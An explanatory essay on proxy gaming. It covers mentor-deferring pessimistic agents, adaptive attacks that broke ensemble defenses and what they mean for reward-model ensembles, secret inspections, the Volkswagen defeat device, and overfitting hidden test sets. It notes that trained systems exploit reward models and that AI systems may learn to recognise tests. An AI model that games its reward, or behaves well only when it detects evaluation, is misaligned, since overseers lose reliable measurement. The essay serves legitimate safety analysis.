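Their agent is uncertain about how the world works and what rewards it will receive. It keeps its most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and finds the plan with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. It also draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by probability, and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. If that estimate exceeds the plan's worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action.

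Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the chance of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a kind covered by the theorem. The designers don't have to describe the event. If nobody has ever dumped waste in the river, the agent probably won't start, even if its reward doesn't account for waste.

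The mentor doesn't have to recognize danger either, which is an advantage over asking people to approve plans, because a person who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident may still fail to see one in a machine's plan. But this guarantee doesn't cover events the mentor has already caused, so a factory that already makes some waste has no such protection against making more. And the result about matching the mentor concerns the reward the agent observes, which may be a poor proxy.

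Cohen and Hutter still have to assume that the true world is among the agent's models of the world, and that the mentor's actual policy is among its models of the mentor. They can make the class of world models so large that the first assumption is harmless, but then nobody can run the computation. They hope that practical approximations will keep the guarantees. The amount of pessimism also matters, and they cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good.

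### Noticing that no candidate fits

People's choices sometimes reveal that the true goal is not among the candidates. Suppose the factory's managers choose plan A over plan B ten times. Both original candidates gave B a 90 percent probability each time, so the odds between them don't change. A learner that only compares candidates treats the choices as ten human errors. But each candidate gave that sequence a probability of one in 10 billion, and a learner that also checks this number has good reason to stop and defer.

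Carey describes a test along these lines by Smitha Milli and colleagues. The system carries out the human's suggestions for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicted them. If the model did badly, the system defers to the human from then on.

The test works only if the missing feature affected the choices the system saw. If the managers had compared only plans with equal amounts of waste, the candidates might have fitted their choices perfectly. The system must also be able to tell the options apart. In Carey's counterexample, the human always picks the better of two actions, but the system's model treats them as one action. The system predicts the human's behavior with perfect accuracy and passes the test, but picks the worse action every time once it starts acting on its own.

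## What do broken ensemble defenses against adversarial examples show?

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. tested reward-model ensembles with ordinary training and best-of-n, not with attacks designed to break them. Defenses for image classifiers have faced harsher tests. For more than a decade, researchers have published such defenses, many of them ensembles, and other researchers have tried to defeat them.

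An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an altered photo of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but a classifier labels it a car. Here the true goal is the label a person would give, and the classifier's scores are the proxy.

Many tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes. Each image is 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each), and the usual rule lets an attacker change each number by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the most damaging change the rule allows.

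Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack. The standard attack computes the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each number to make the classifier more wrong. It takes a small step that way, pulls back any number that has passed the limit, and repeats. An attack can fail because the defense is good or because the attack is weak, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It means little unless someone has tried an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defense.

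### Weak defenses in combination

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They measured how much an attacker had to change an image to fool each defense, using the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, which were scaled from 0 to 1.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers reported that one version told normal images from adversarial ones with 98.8 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.5 percent on CIFAR-10, but they tested it against attacks that ignored the defense. Warren He and colleagues then designed an attack that took the defense into account, and it succeeded on every image they tried. On digits, it needed an average change of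 4.76, compared with 3.86 against color reduction alone and 1.38 with no defense.

On CIFAR-10, fooling the combined defense took a smaller change to the image (0.60) than fooling color reduction alone (0.95). An image that fools the combined defense will nearly always fool the color-reduced classifier too, so the attack on color reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked. Even a successful attack may therefore make a defense look stronger than it is.

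A second ensemble had one classifier for all ten digits and 20 specialists for subsets of them. Its designers expected that no attacker could fool the general classifier and all the relevant specialists at once. The adaptive attack did so for every image, though it had to change the images 81 percent more than it did to fool a single classifier.

He et al. also combined three separately published detectors of adversarial examples and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. A successful attack had to change the image by 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an undefended network. The combinations made attacks somewhat harder, but the changes needed were still small.

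### Defenses that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The classifiers still got slightly altered versions of almost every image wrong, but the standard attack couldn't find those versions.

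Thermometer encoding, for example, converts each color value into a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change to the color usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran the defense as designed but replaced the conversion with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against defenses that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

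| Defense | Images | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains it to classify them correctly. Used alone, it kept 47 percent accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding lowered accuracy to 30 percent, probably because the training then used a weak attack. Adding a second defense to a good one can therefore reduce robustness.

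### Ensembles trained to disagree

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them. Three were ensembles, each with a plausible way of making its members fail differently.

In the error-correcting-code defense, each member made a different yes-or-no prediction about the image, such as whether it belonged to one of five particular classes. The combined predictions identify the class even if a few members are wrong. The defense's claimed accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 57 percent. When Tramèr and colleagues removed some numerically unstable steps before computing the gradient, accuracy fell below 5 percent.

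Another ensemble was trained with a term that rewarded its members for spreading their probability differently over the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48 percent accuracy against attacks that could change each color value by up to 1 percent of its range, about a third of the usual limit. They had stopped their main attacks after 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26 percent, and running 250 steps cut it to 10 percent. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

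EMPIR took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. An attack on the plain average of their outputs cut accuracy to 1.5 percent. The designers had reported 13.5 percent under attacks that were allowed to change the input more than three times as much.

Some gains from combining models remained under adaptive attack. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the design of error-correcting-code ensembles and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles under these attacks. Adversarial training improved them further.

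### An "anti-Goodhart ensemble"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, cited Goodhart's law and set out to build an "anti-Goodhart ensemble". Their classifier takes each image at four resolutions, with added noise, and collects predictions from several layers of one network. They had found that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction for an image of a dog to "car", earlier layers often still predict "dog".

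The method combines the layers' predictions using an idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its median or, for example, third-highest score across the layers, so that one overconfident layer can't decide the result. The paper reported that, without adversarial training, the method was about 72 percent accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

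Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the classifier from the released code. It was 62 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard package that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had used. To check whether that kind of testing was strong enough, Zhang and colleagues altered the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60 percent of the time.

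Their own attack worked mainly by creating images that fooled a modified version of the defense, then testing them on the real one. The modified version replaced the auction rule with a plain average, which has a smoother gradient.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 plain gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same attack, prepared on the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
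| Gradient also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug. It ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's changes from the end of the previous stage rather than from the original image, so the total could exceed the limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that some changes reached 20 times the limit, and added that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks stay within it. The corrected figures in the table show some robustness, since an undefended classifier would score near zero, but they are far below 62 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images and did not test the versions with adversarial training, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 78 and 51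 percent.

The pattern also appears in language models that take images as input. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several vision encoders, the networks that convert images into input for a language model, and found that the weakest encoder limited the robustness of the combination.

### Why one search can beat every member

He and colleagues attacked each ensemble as a single function, using its gradient. For the digit specialists, they added up how far each relevant classifier was from the wrong answer they wanted and minimized the sum. For the three detectors, they minimized the highest of the three detection scores.

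A rough calculation shows how much harder the extra members make the search. Suppose each of k classifiers fails when the image moves a distance r in the direction to which that classifier is most sensitive. Suppose also that they respond linearly, and that the cosine of the angle between any two of these directions is ρ. The shortest change that fools them all points along the sum of the directions and has length

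r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

The fraction under the root is the effective number of judges from the earlier calculation about correlated errors. Fooling three classifiers with unrelated directions takes a change 1.73 times as large as fooling one. With ρ = 0.4, adding more classifiers never raises the factor above 1.58. Real networks aren't linear, but the 60 percent increase for the three detectors is in the same range.

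Voting can also reduce accuracy once an attack is strong enough. Suppose 51 classifiers vote independently on a two-way choice. If an attack leaves each one 60 percent likely to be right, the majority is right 93 percent of the time, but if it leaves each one only 40 percent likely to be right, the majority is right 7 percent of the time. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) reported this kind of reversal from averaging 50 noisy runs of one network. The ensemble was about 8 percentage points more accurate than a single run under weak attacks, and less accurate under strong ones.

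### Why the members share weaknesses

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one model also fools another that the attacker never used. Images made to fool the first of the three detectors also fooled the third 96 percent of the time. Only 21 percent of images made to fool the third also fooled the first, so transfer can't explain the whole failure, and the joint search explains the rest.

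In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed transfer between networks to patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Training rewards a classifier for using any predictive pattern, including ones people can't see. Two networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses them fools both.

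To test this, they took the CIFAR-10 training images, picked a new class at random for each one, changed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the dataset looked thoroughly mislabeled. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3 percent of normal test images correctly, when guessing would give 10 percent, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes. In a related test with five network designs, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from such a dataset.

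Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of network weights. An ensemble should help against bugs because its members are unlikely to share them, but it helps much less against fragile patterns in the data that every member has learned.

### How far the comparison with reward models holds

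*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the same weakness threatens most plans for aligning AI systems, because these plans use helper models to train or check a main system. When the helper is a reward model, training maximizes its score, so the main system is rewarded for exploiting the helper's mistakes. The essay rates the risk lower for tools that only inspect a finished system, since training doesn't directly reward the system for fooling them.

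Ensemble defenses against adversarial examples closely resemble ensembles of reward models. Rejecting an image when any detector flags it is the same idea as scoring an answer by the lowest reward it receives. An attacker has to build a joint objective that covers every member of the ensemble, but a developer who trains a language model on an ensemble's combined score provides that objective as part of training.

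However, an attacker in the image contest can't change an image's correct label, so every successful attack makes the classifier wrong. A language model can raise its reward by giving better answers as well as by exploiting the reward model's errors. This is why the gold score rises at first in the reward-model experiments, while an attack on a classifier does damage from the start.

Best-of-n is also a much weaker attack than gradient search. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs, a random change typically moves the score about 1/55 as far as the best change of the same length. Getting even a tenth as far as the best change takes about 70 million random draws, or 17 nats of best-of-n, while the gradient gives the best change in one step. Best-of-n results are therefore weak evidence of what a deliberate search would find.

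Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between. It usually uses only the scores of sampled answers, not the reward model's gradient, but it builds on each improvement. The FAR.AI essay concedes that the "adversary" may be a fairly unintelligent training process. But hiding the gradient gives no lasting protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's outputs sometimes work where gradient-based attacks fail.

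Developers can restrain training with a KL penalty or stop it early, but they can't impose these limits on an attacker. Athalye and colleagues reject any defense whose security depends on the attacker using little computing power. However, an image attacker has to stay very close to a real image, while a language model may write anything, though the KL penalty discourages large departures from its original behavior. With no limit on how much the image can change, a good attack should bring any classifier's robust accuracy to zero.

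### Defenses with a proof

Some ensembles do resist every attack within a stated limit. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the top label with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then no change shorter than

σ × z(p)

can alter the result, where z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Moving the image by a distance δ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ/σ standard deviations, and a shift of that size can reduce z(p) by at most δ/σ, whatever the classifier is like inside.

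With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by the usual 8/255 moves the image by 1.74, three times as far. Using more copies raises the limit slowly. If all copies get the same label, the certified limit at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. Adding more noise also raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognize. The FAR.AI essay reports that DensePure, a leading certified method in 2022, guaranteed the right answer on 77.8 percent of ImageNet images, and on 54.6 percent when the allowed change was three times as large. The best ordinary classifiers were right on 91 percent of unaltered images.

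The proof works because the defender adds the noise and so knows it is independent across copies. Nobody knows that the errors of several reward models are independent. Smoothing guarantees only that a label stays the same, so it doesn't correct a classifier that mislabels the original image. Smoothing a reward model might stop a trivial rewording from raising an answer's score, but a model that overrates lists would still overrate them. The guarantee also covers only limited changes to the input, while reinforcement learning is meant to produce answers unlike the ones the system started with.

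### Testing reward-model ensembles like defenses

The fall from 62 to 11 percent does not predict how reward-model ensembles will perform, because robust accuracy counts an image as lost if even one change to it fools the ensemble, whereas developers care about the average quality of what a system actually writes. The lesson that a defense can pass a weak test and fail a stronger one carries over better. The diversity-trained ensemble looked sound after 10 attack steps but failed after 250. Coste and colleagues' pessimistic ensembles likewise held up under reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty but not without one.

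Following the approach of Tramèr and colleagues, researchers would test the ensemble by trying to make it fail. They would lower the penalty step by step, train until the reward stopped rising, and repeat each run with several seeds and training methods. They would also search directly for answers that every member of the ensemble scores too highly, and have people judge them. An ensemble that withstood these tests would have much better support than the present experiments provide, but only against the kinds of attack tried.

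## When does secret or unannounced measurement deter gaming?

The researchers who broke the image defenses knew exactly how each one worked. People who set a measure can try to withhold this knowledge. An examiner can hide what an exam will cover, an inspector can hide when a visit will happen, and an employer can hide how heavily each part of a job counts toward a bonus. They hope that people who can't tell which behavior will count will behave well all the time.

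### The deterrence condition

Take someone who gains 10 by cheating and pays a penalty of 100 if an inspector is watching. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of inspection × penalty > gain.

With an inspection chance of 0.2, the average penalty is 20, twice the gain from cheating. Any chance above 0.1 would be enough to deter cheating, assuming that inspectors never miss it and that the cheater cares only about the average result.

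Deterrence depends on the chance of inspection at the moment the cheater decides whether to cheat. Suppose the cheater recognizes 90 percent of inspections and behaves well during those. Out of 100 occasions, 20 are inspections, and the cheater spots 18 of them. That leaves 82 occasions when the cheater sees no sign of an inspection. Only 2 of these are inspections, so the chance is about 0.024. The average penalty falls to 2.4, and cheating is worthwhile again. The inspectors see good behavior on 18 of their 20 visits.

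If p is the chance of inspection and q is the share of inspections the cheater recognizes, the chance when all seems clear is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). With a gain of 10, this gives:

| Share of inspections the cheater recognizes | Chance when all seems clear (p = 0.2) | Penalty needed (p = 0.2) | Inspection chance needed (penalty 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 90 | 0.18 |
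| 90% | 0.024 | 410 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.0025 | about 4,000 | 0.92 |

Once cheaters recognize most inspections, disguising inspections helps more than adding new ones. False alarms help too, because a cheater who mistakes an ordinary occasion for an inspection behaves well. But if the cheater in the example wrongly suspected half of all ordinary occasions, the chance of an inspection on an unsuspected occasion would rise only to 0.048, which is still too low to deter cheating.

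People also have to know that inspections happen, because an inspection nobody expects can catch cheating but can't deter it. An inspector who wants deterrence should therefore publish the odds and the penalty, and keep only the dates secret.

### When to announce what a test covers

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to speed traps. Police who can watch only part of a road can announce where they will be or keep it secret. A school whose exam can cover only part of the syllabus can likewise announce the topics or keep them secret.

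For example, suppose a syllabus has ten topics, the exam covers two, and knowing a topic that comes up is worth 100 units of effort to a student. If the school hides the choice of topics, each has a 0.2 chance of coming up, so learning one is worth 20 units on average. A student who needs 10 units of effort to learn a topic learns all ten, while a student who needs 30 learns none. If the school announces the two topics, both students learn only those two.

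Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard. In the example, hiding which topics will be tested produces more learning overall if more than a fifth of the students find learning easier. If testing were cheap enough for the school to test four topics, learning a hidden topic would be worth 40, and both kinds of student would learn all ten.

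Police face the same threshold when they decide how to spread their patrols. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that short, random periods of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy. If drivers gain 10 from speeding and the penalty is 100, a 5 percent chance of getting caught every day deters nobody. If police concentrate the same effort on a third of the days, the chance rises to 15 percent on those days, and drivers who know about the crackdown slow down while it lasts.

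### When to hide the weights

Hidden weights deter gaming because people dislike risk. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an employee with two tasks, one easier for them than the other. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome, where λ is greater than 1. The employer wants effort on both tasks but doesn't know which one the employee finds easier.

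If both tasks pay the same, the employee does only the easier one. To get effort on both, the employer has to pay λ times as much for the harder task. But if the employer offers one contract for each kind of employee, employees will choose the contract meant for the other kind, because it pays more for the task they find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts that pay a fixed rate per unit of performance on each task can get both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.

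Now let a fair coin decide which task pays, and keep the result secret until the work is done. A risk-averse employee will hedge by doing some of each. If the chosen task pays β per unit and the other pays nothing, an employee who works on both will put in more effort on the easier task by

log λ / (rβ),

where r measures risk aversion. With λ = 1.2, β = 1 and r = 4, the efforts are about 0.23 and 0.19. Doubling r halves the gap. If r is below about 0.4, the employee ignores the harder task.

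The employer has to compensate the employee for the added risk, so hiding the weights isn't always worth it. Published weights do better in any of these cases:

- The employer knows which task the employee finds easier.
- The employee isn't risk-averse enough to hedge.
- The employer's need for balance is no stronger than the employee's preference between the tasks.

Hiding the weights on the performance measures works better for the employer than announcing them if the employer values balance between the tasks enough and the employee only slightly prefers one task. It also works better if the employee is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise, or if the noise in the two measures is almost perfectly correlated. In these extreme cases, the employer does nearly as well as if the employee's preference were public knowledge.

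The comparison leaves out more complicated pay formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a published nonlinear contract could give the same incentives at lower cost, but argue it would be hard to describe and understand.

Hidden weights deter gaming only when the agent being measured is risk-averse, which limits their use with AI systems. If a developer trains a system to maximize its average score and draws the weights at random each time, the system has no reason to hedge, because its average score is the same as it would be if each weight were fixed at its average. Hedging also doesn't protect anything that has no chance of counting toward the score, such as waste in the earlier factory example.

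### Public targets and public schedules

In the 2000s, the English government published targets for health services and backed them with harsh sanctions. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" in *What's measured is what matters*. They argue that the system rested on the assumptions that part of performance could stand for the whole and that gaming didn't matter.

Waiting times fell sharply, according to the journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research. But meeting a target did not always mean better service. One target was to offer every patient a general practitioner appointment within two working days. *Performance targets*, a web page that credits the example to Bevan and Hood, reports that in 2005 many practices stopped taking bookings more than two or three days ahead. Bevan and Hood's article *Have targets improved performance in the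 English NHS?* points out that when reported figures meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell real success from gaming.

According to Ederer and colleagues, Bevan and Hood argued in 2004 for more randomness in how the government assessed hospitals. They compared random assessment to an unseen exam, for which the safest preparation is to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made much the same case for civil-service exams in 1830. People in England gamed published targets, but that doesn't show whether random assessment would have reduced gaming.

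Air-pollution monitoring offers clearer evidence, because satellites can measure pollution on days when ground monitors don't. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 such sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

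Gaming probably explains the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where one-in-six-day sites closed. It was more than 7 percent in counties that risked penalties because their pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have measured and hardly changed on the others, so polluters had been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving pollution to different days. Like announced speed traps, the published schedule brought some real improvement, but only on monitored days.

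Local governments probably contributed to the pollution gap. The federal penalties fall on whole areas rather than single factories, and local agencies can ask residents to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Zou found that agencies were 10 percent more likely to issue these warnings on monitored days. This increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can't explain much of the gap by itself.

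Measuring every day would remove the problem. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this would cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six. For the roughly 600 sites involved, the difference comes to $12 million a year. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap between measured and unmeasured days was under 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

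Random dates might also work, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one. The dates would be hard to keep secret from local agencies that run the monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked strategic.

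### Visits and tests that people recognize

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. They spend a week watching how the hospital works. Staff can't prepare for a particular date, but they can see the inspectors once they arrive.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reports that the study covered 1.7 million Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, and that 7.03 percent of those admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93 percent in inspection weeks and 6.41 percent in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the difference was 0.38 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval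 from 0.03 to 0.74.

The interval nearly reaches zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the number of admissions or the length of stay, which makes it less likely that hospitals just admitted fewer or different patients. The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while inspectors were present. If so, the threat of a surprise visit did not keep care at that standard all year. It may still have raised standards somewhat, but the study can't show this because it didn't include hospitals that never expected a visit.

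Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of affected cars in the United States at nearly half a million.

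If the software recognizes every test, q is 1 and the chance of inspection when it detects no test is zero, however often regulators test. A different kind of measurement exposed Volkswagen. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from cars in use, and their results raised the first questions. AI systems may also learn to tell tests from ordinary use, even if nobody programs them to.

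### What secrecy costs

Secrecy takes guidance away from people who want to do well honestly. In the exam example, the student who finds studying hard learns two topics if the school names them and nothing if it doesn't.

Secrecy can also hurt the institution that keeps the secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers such as the rules banks use to decide who gets a loan. It defines the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when applicants don't know the rule, minus its error rate when they do. The paper gives a condition under which this price is positive, which means that publishing the rule makes its decisions more accurate.

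For example, a bank might want to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 50, when anyone can inflate their reported score by up to 10 points. If the bank allows for this by publishing a cutoff of 60, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 reports 60 and gets a loan. Nobody with a true score below 50 can reach the cutoff, so the published rule makes no mistakes.

If the bank hides the cutoff, applicants have to guess it, perhaps from what happened to their friends. Suppose they guess 65. People with true scores between 50 and 55 think they have no chance and don't inflate their scores, so the bank rejects them even though they are good borrowers. If applicants guess 52, people between 52 and 60 think they already qualify, and the bank rejects them too. A bank that knew what applicants believed could adjust the cutoff, but applicants will believe different things.

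The example depends on the bank knowing how far people can inflate their scores. If some people could add 30 points and others none, no single cutoff would separate good borrowers from bad, and publishing the cutoff would most help those best able to game it. Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can backfire, but not that it usually does.

Secrecy also weakens accountability, because outsiders can't check a hidden measure. Law schools have gamed the *U.S. News* rankings by cutting the number of full-time students to raise median test scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates. Ederer and colleagues note that the magazine responded by signaling that it would reveal less about its method. That may make gaming harder, but it leaves applicants less able to judge whether the ranking measures anything they care about.

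Zou could compare monitored and unmonitored days because the EPA had published the calendar. A regulator that keeps its monitoring dates secret could still allow the same comparison by publishing them afterwards. Publishing old exam questions or scores is riskier, since people can use them to work out what the next test will reward.

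## How long can a hidden test be reused?

Machine-learning researchers also hide test answers. The organizers of a test collect a set of examples, called a test set, and keep the correct labels secret. Developers submit predictions and get back a score, which is a proxy for the true goal of accuracy on fresh examples from the same source. Each score depends on all the hidden labels, so it reveals a little about them. A developer who submits often enough can overfit to the test, raising the score without raising accuracy on fresh examples.

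### Raising a score without learning anything

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only random guesses and their scores. On a test with n yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote of the kept sheets.

A random sheet's score typically misses one half by 1/(2√n), which is 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 questions. The kept sheets are the lucky ones, so on average each is right on about 50.6 percent of the questions. One such sheet is nearly useless, but voting adds up the small advantages. A normal approximation puts the final score at

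Φ(0.56 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Submissions | Score with 4,000 questions | Score with 40,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| 400 | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| 4,000 | 71.4% | 57.1% |

The attack raises the score only on the labels used to compute it. When Blum and Hardt ran it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score, the final sheet did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

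Most of the gain comes from the last submission, which is the only one that depends on earlier scores. The best of 1,000 random answer sheets would score only about 52.6 percent on 4,000 questions.

Researchers can make the same mistake by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 hidden test examples and 10,000 attributes that were pure noise. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 strongest and combined them by vote into a classifier. Because the analyst had used the test set both to choose the attributes and to grade the classifier, the classifier scored over 63 percent on that set, although its true accuracy was 50 percent.

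### How noise makes a test last longer

Suppose a developer asks k questions about averages over a population, such as a model's error rate, and wants every answer to be within α of the truth with high probability. The organizer has n examples drawn independently from that population. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give these requirements, leaving out constants and, in the last row, logarithmic factors:

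| Developer's questions | Organizer's answers | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | Exact test averages | log k / α² |
| May depend on earlier answers | Exact test averages | k / α² |
| May depend on earlier answers | Test averages plus random noise | √k / α² |

At a fixed accuracy, n examples therefore support roughly n adaptive questions if the answers are exact and roughly n² if they are noisy. The result in the last row holds for any strategy the developer uses, as long as each question averages a quantity between 0 and 1. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues had proved a slightly weaker version of that result in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

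The coin-flip attack shows why less accurate scores can make a test last longer. The attacker learns from chance deviations of about 0.8 points in the scores. If the organizer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score, which sheets the attacker keeps depends mostly on the noise. Getting 61 percent of the 4,000 hidden labels right then takes about 40,000 submissions instead of 1,000. Reaching the same accuracy on 40,000 labels takes about 4 million submissions instead of 10,000. The noise also prevents honest developers from seeing improvements of a point or two.

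The general proof uses differential privacy. A randomized method is differentially private if changing any single example barely changes the probability of any output. The developer's next question then also barely depends on any single example, so the test set remains almost as representative for that question as for one fixed in advance.

The reusable holdout, from a 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, applies this protection only where it is needed. When a developer submits a model, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the hidden data. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. Otherwise it returns the hidden average plus noise and deducts one unit from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

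With n independently drawn hidden examples, the number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit the training data. In the simulation with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 percent accuracy, although the settings were too small for the proof to apply. A hostile developer could reach the limit on overfitting questions by submitting models that memorize the training data.

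### Why no efficient method does much better

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which matches the number that can be answered by adding noise. Both results assume, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require the number of yes-or-no attributes per example to grow faster than log n.

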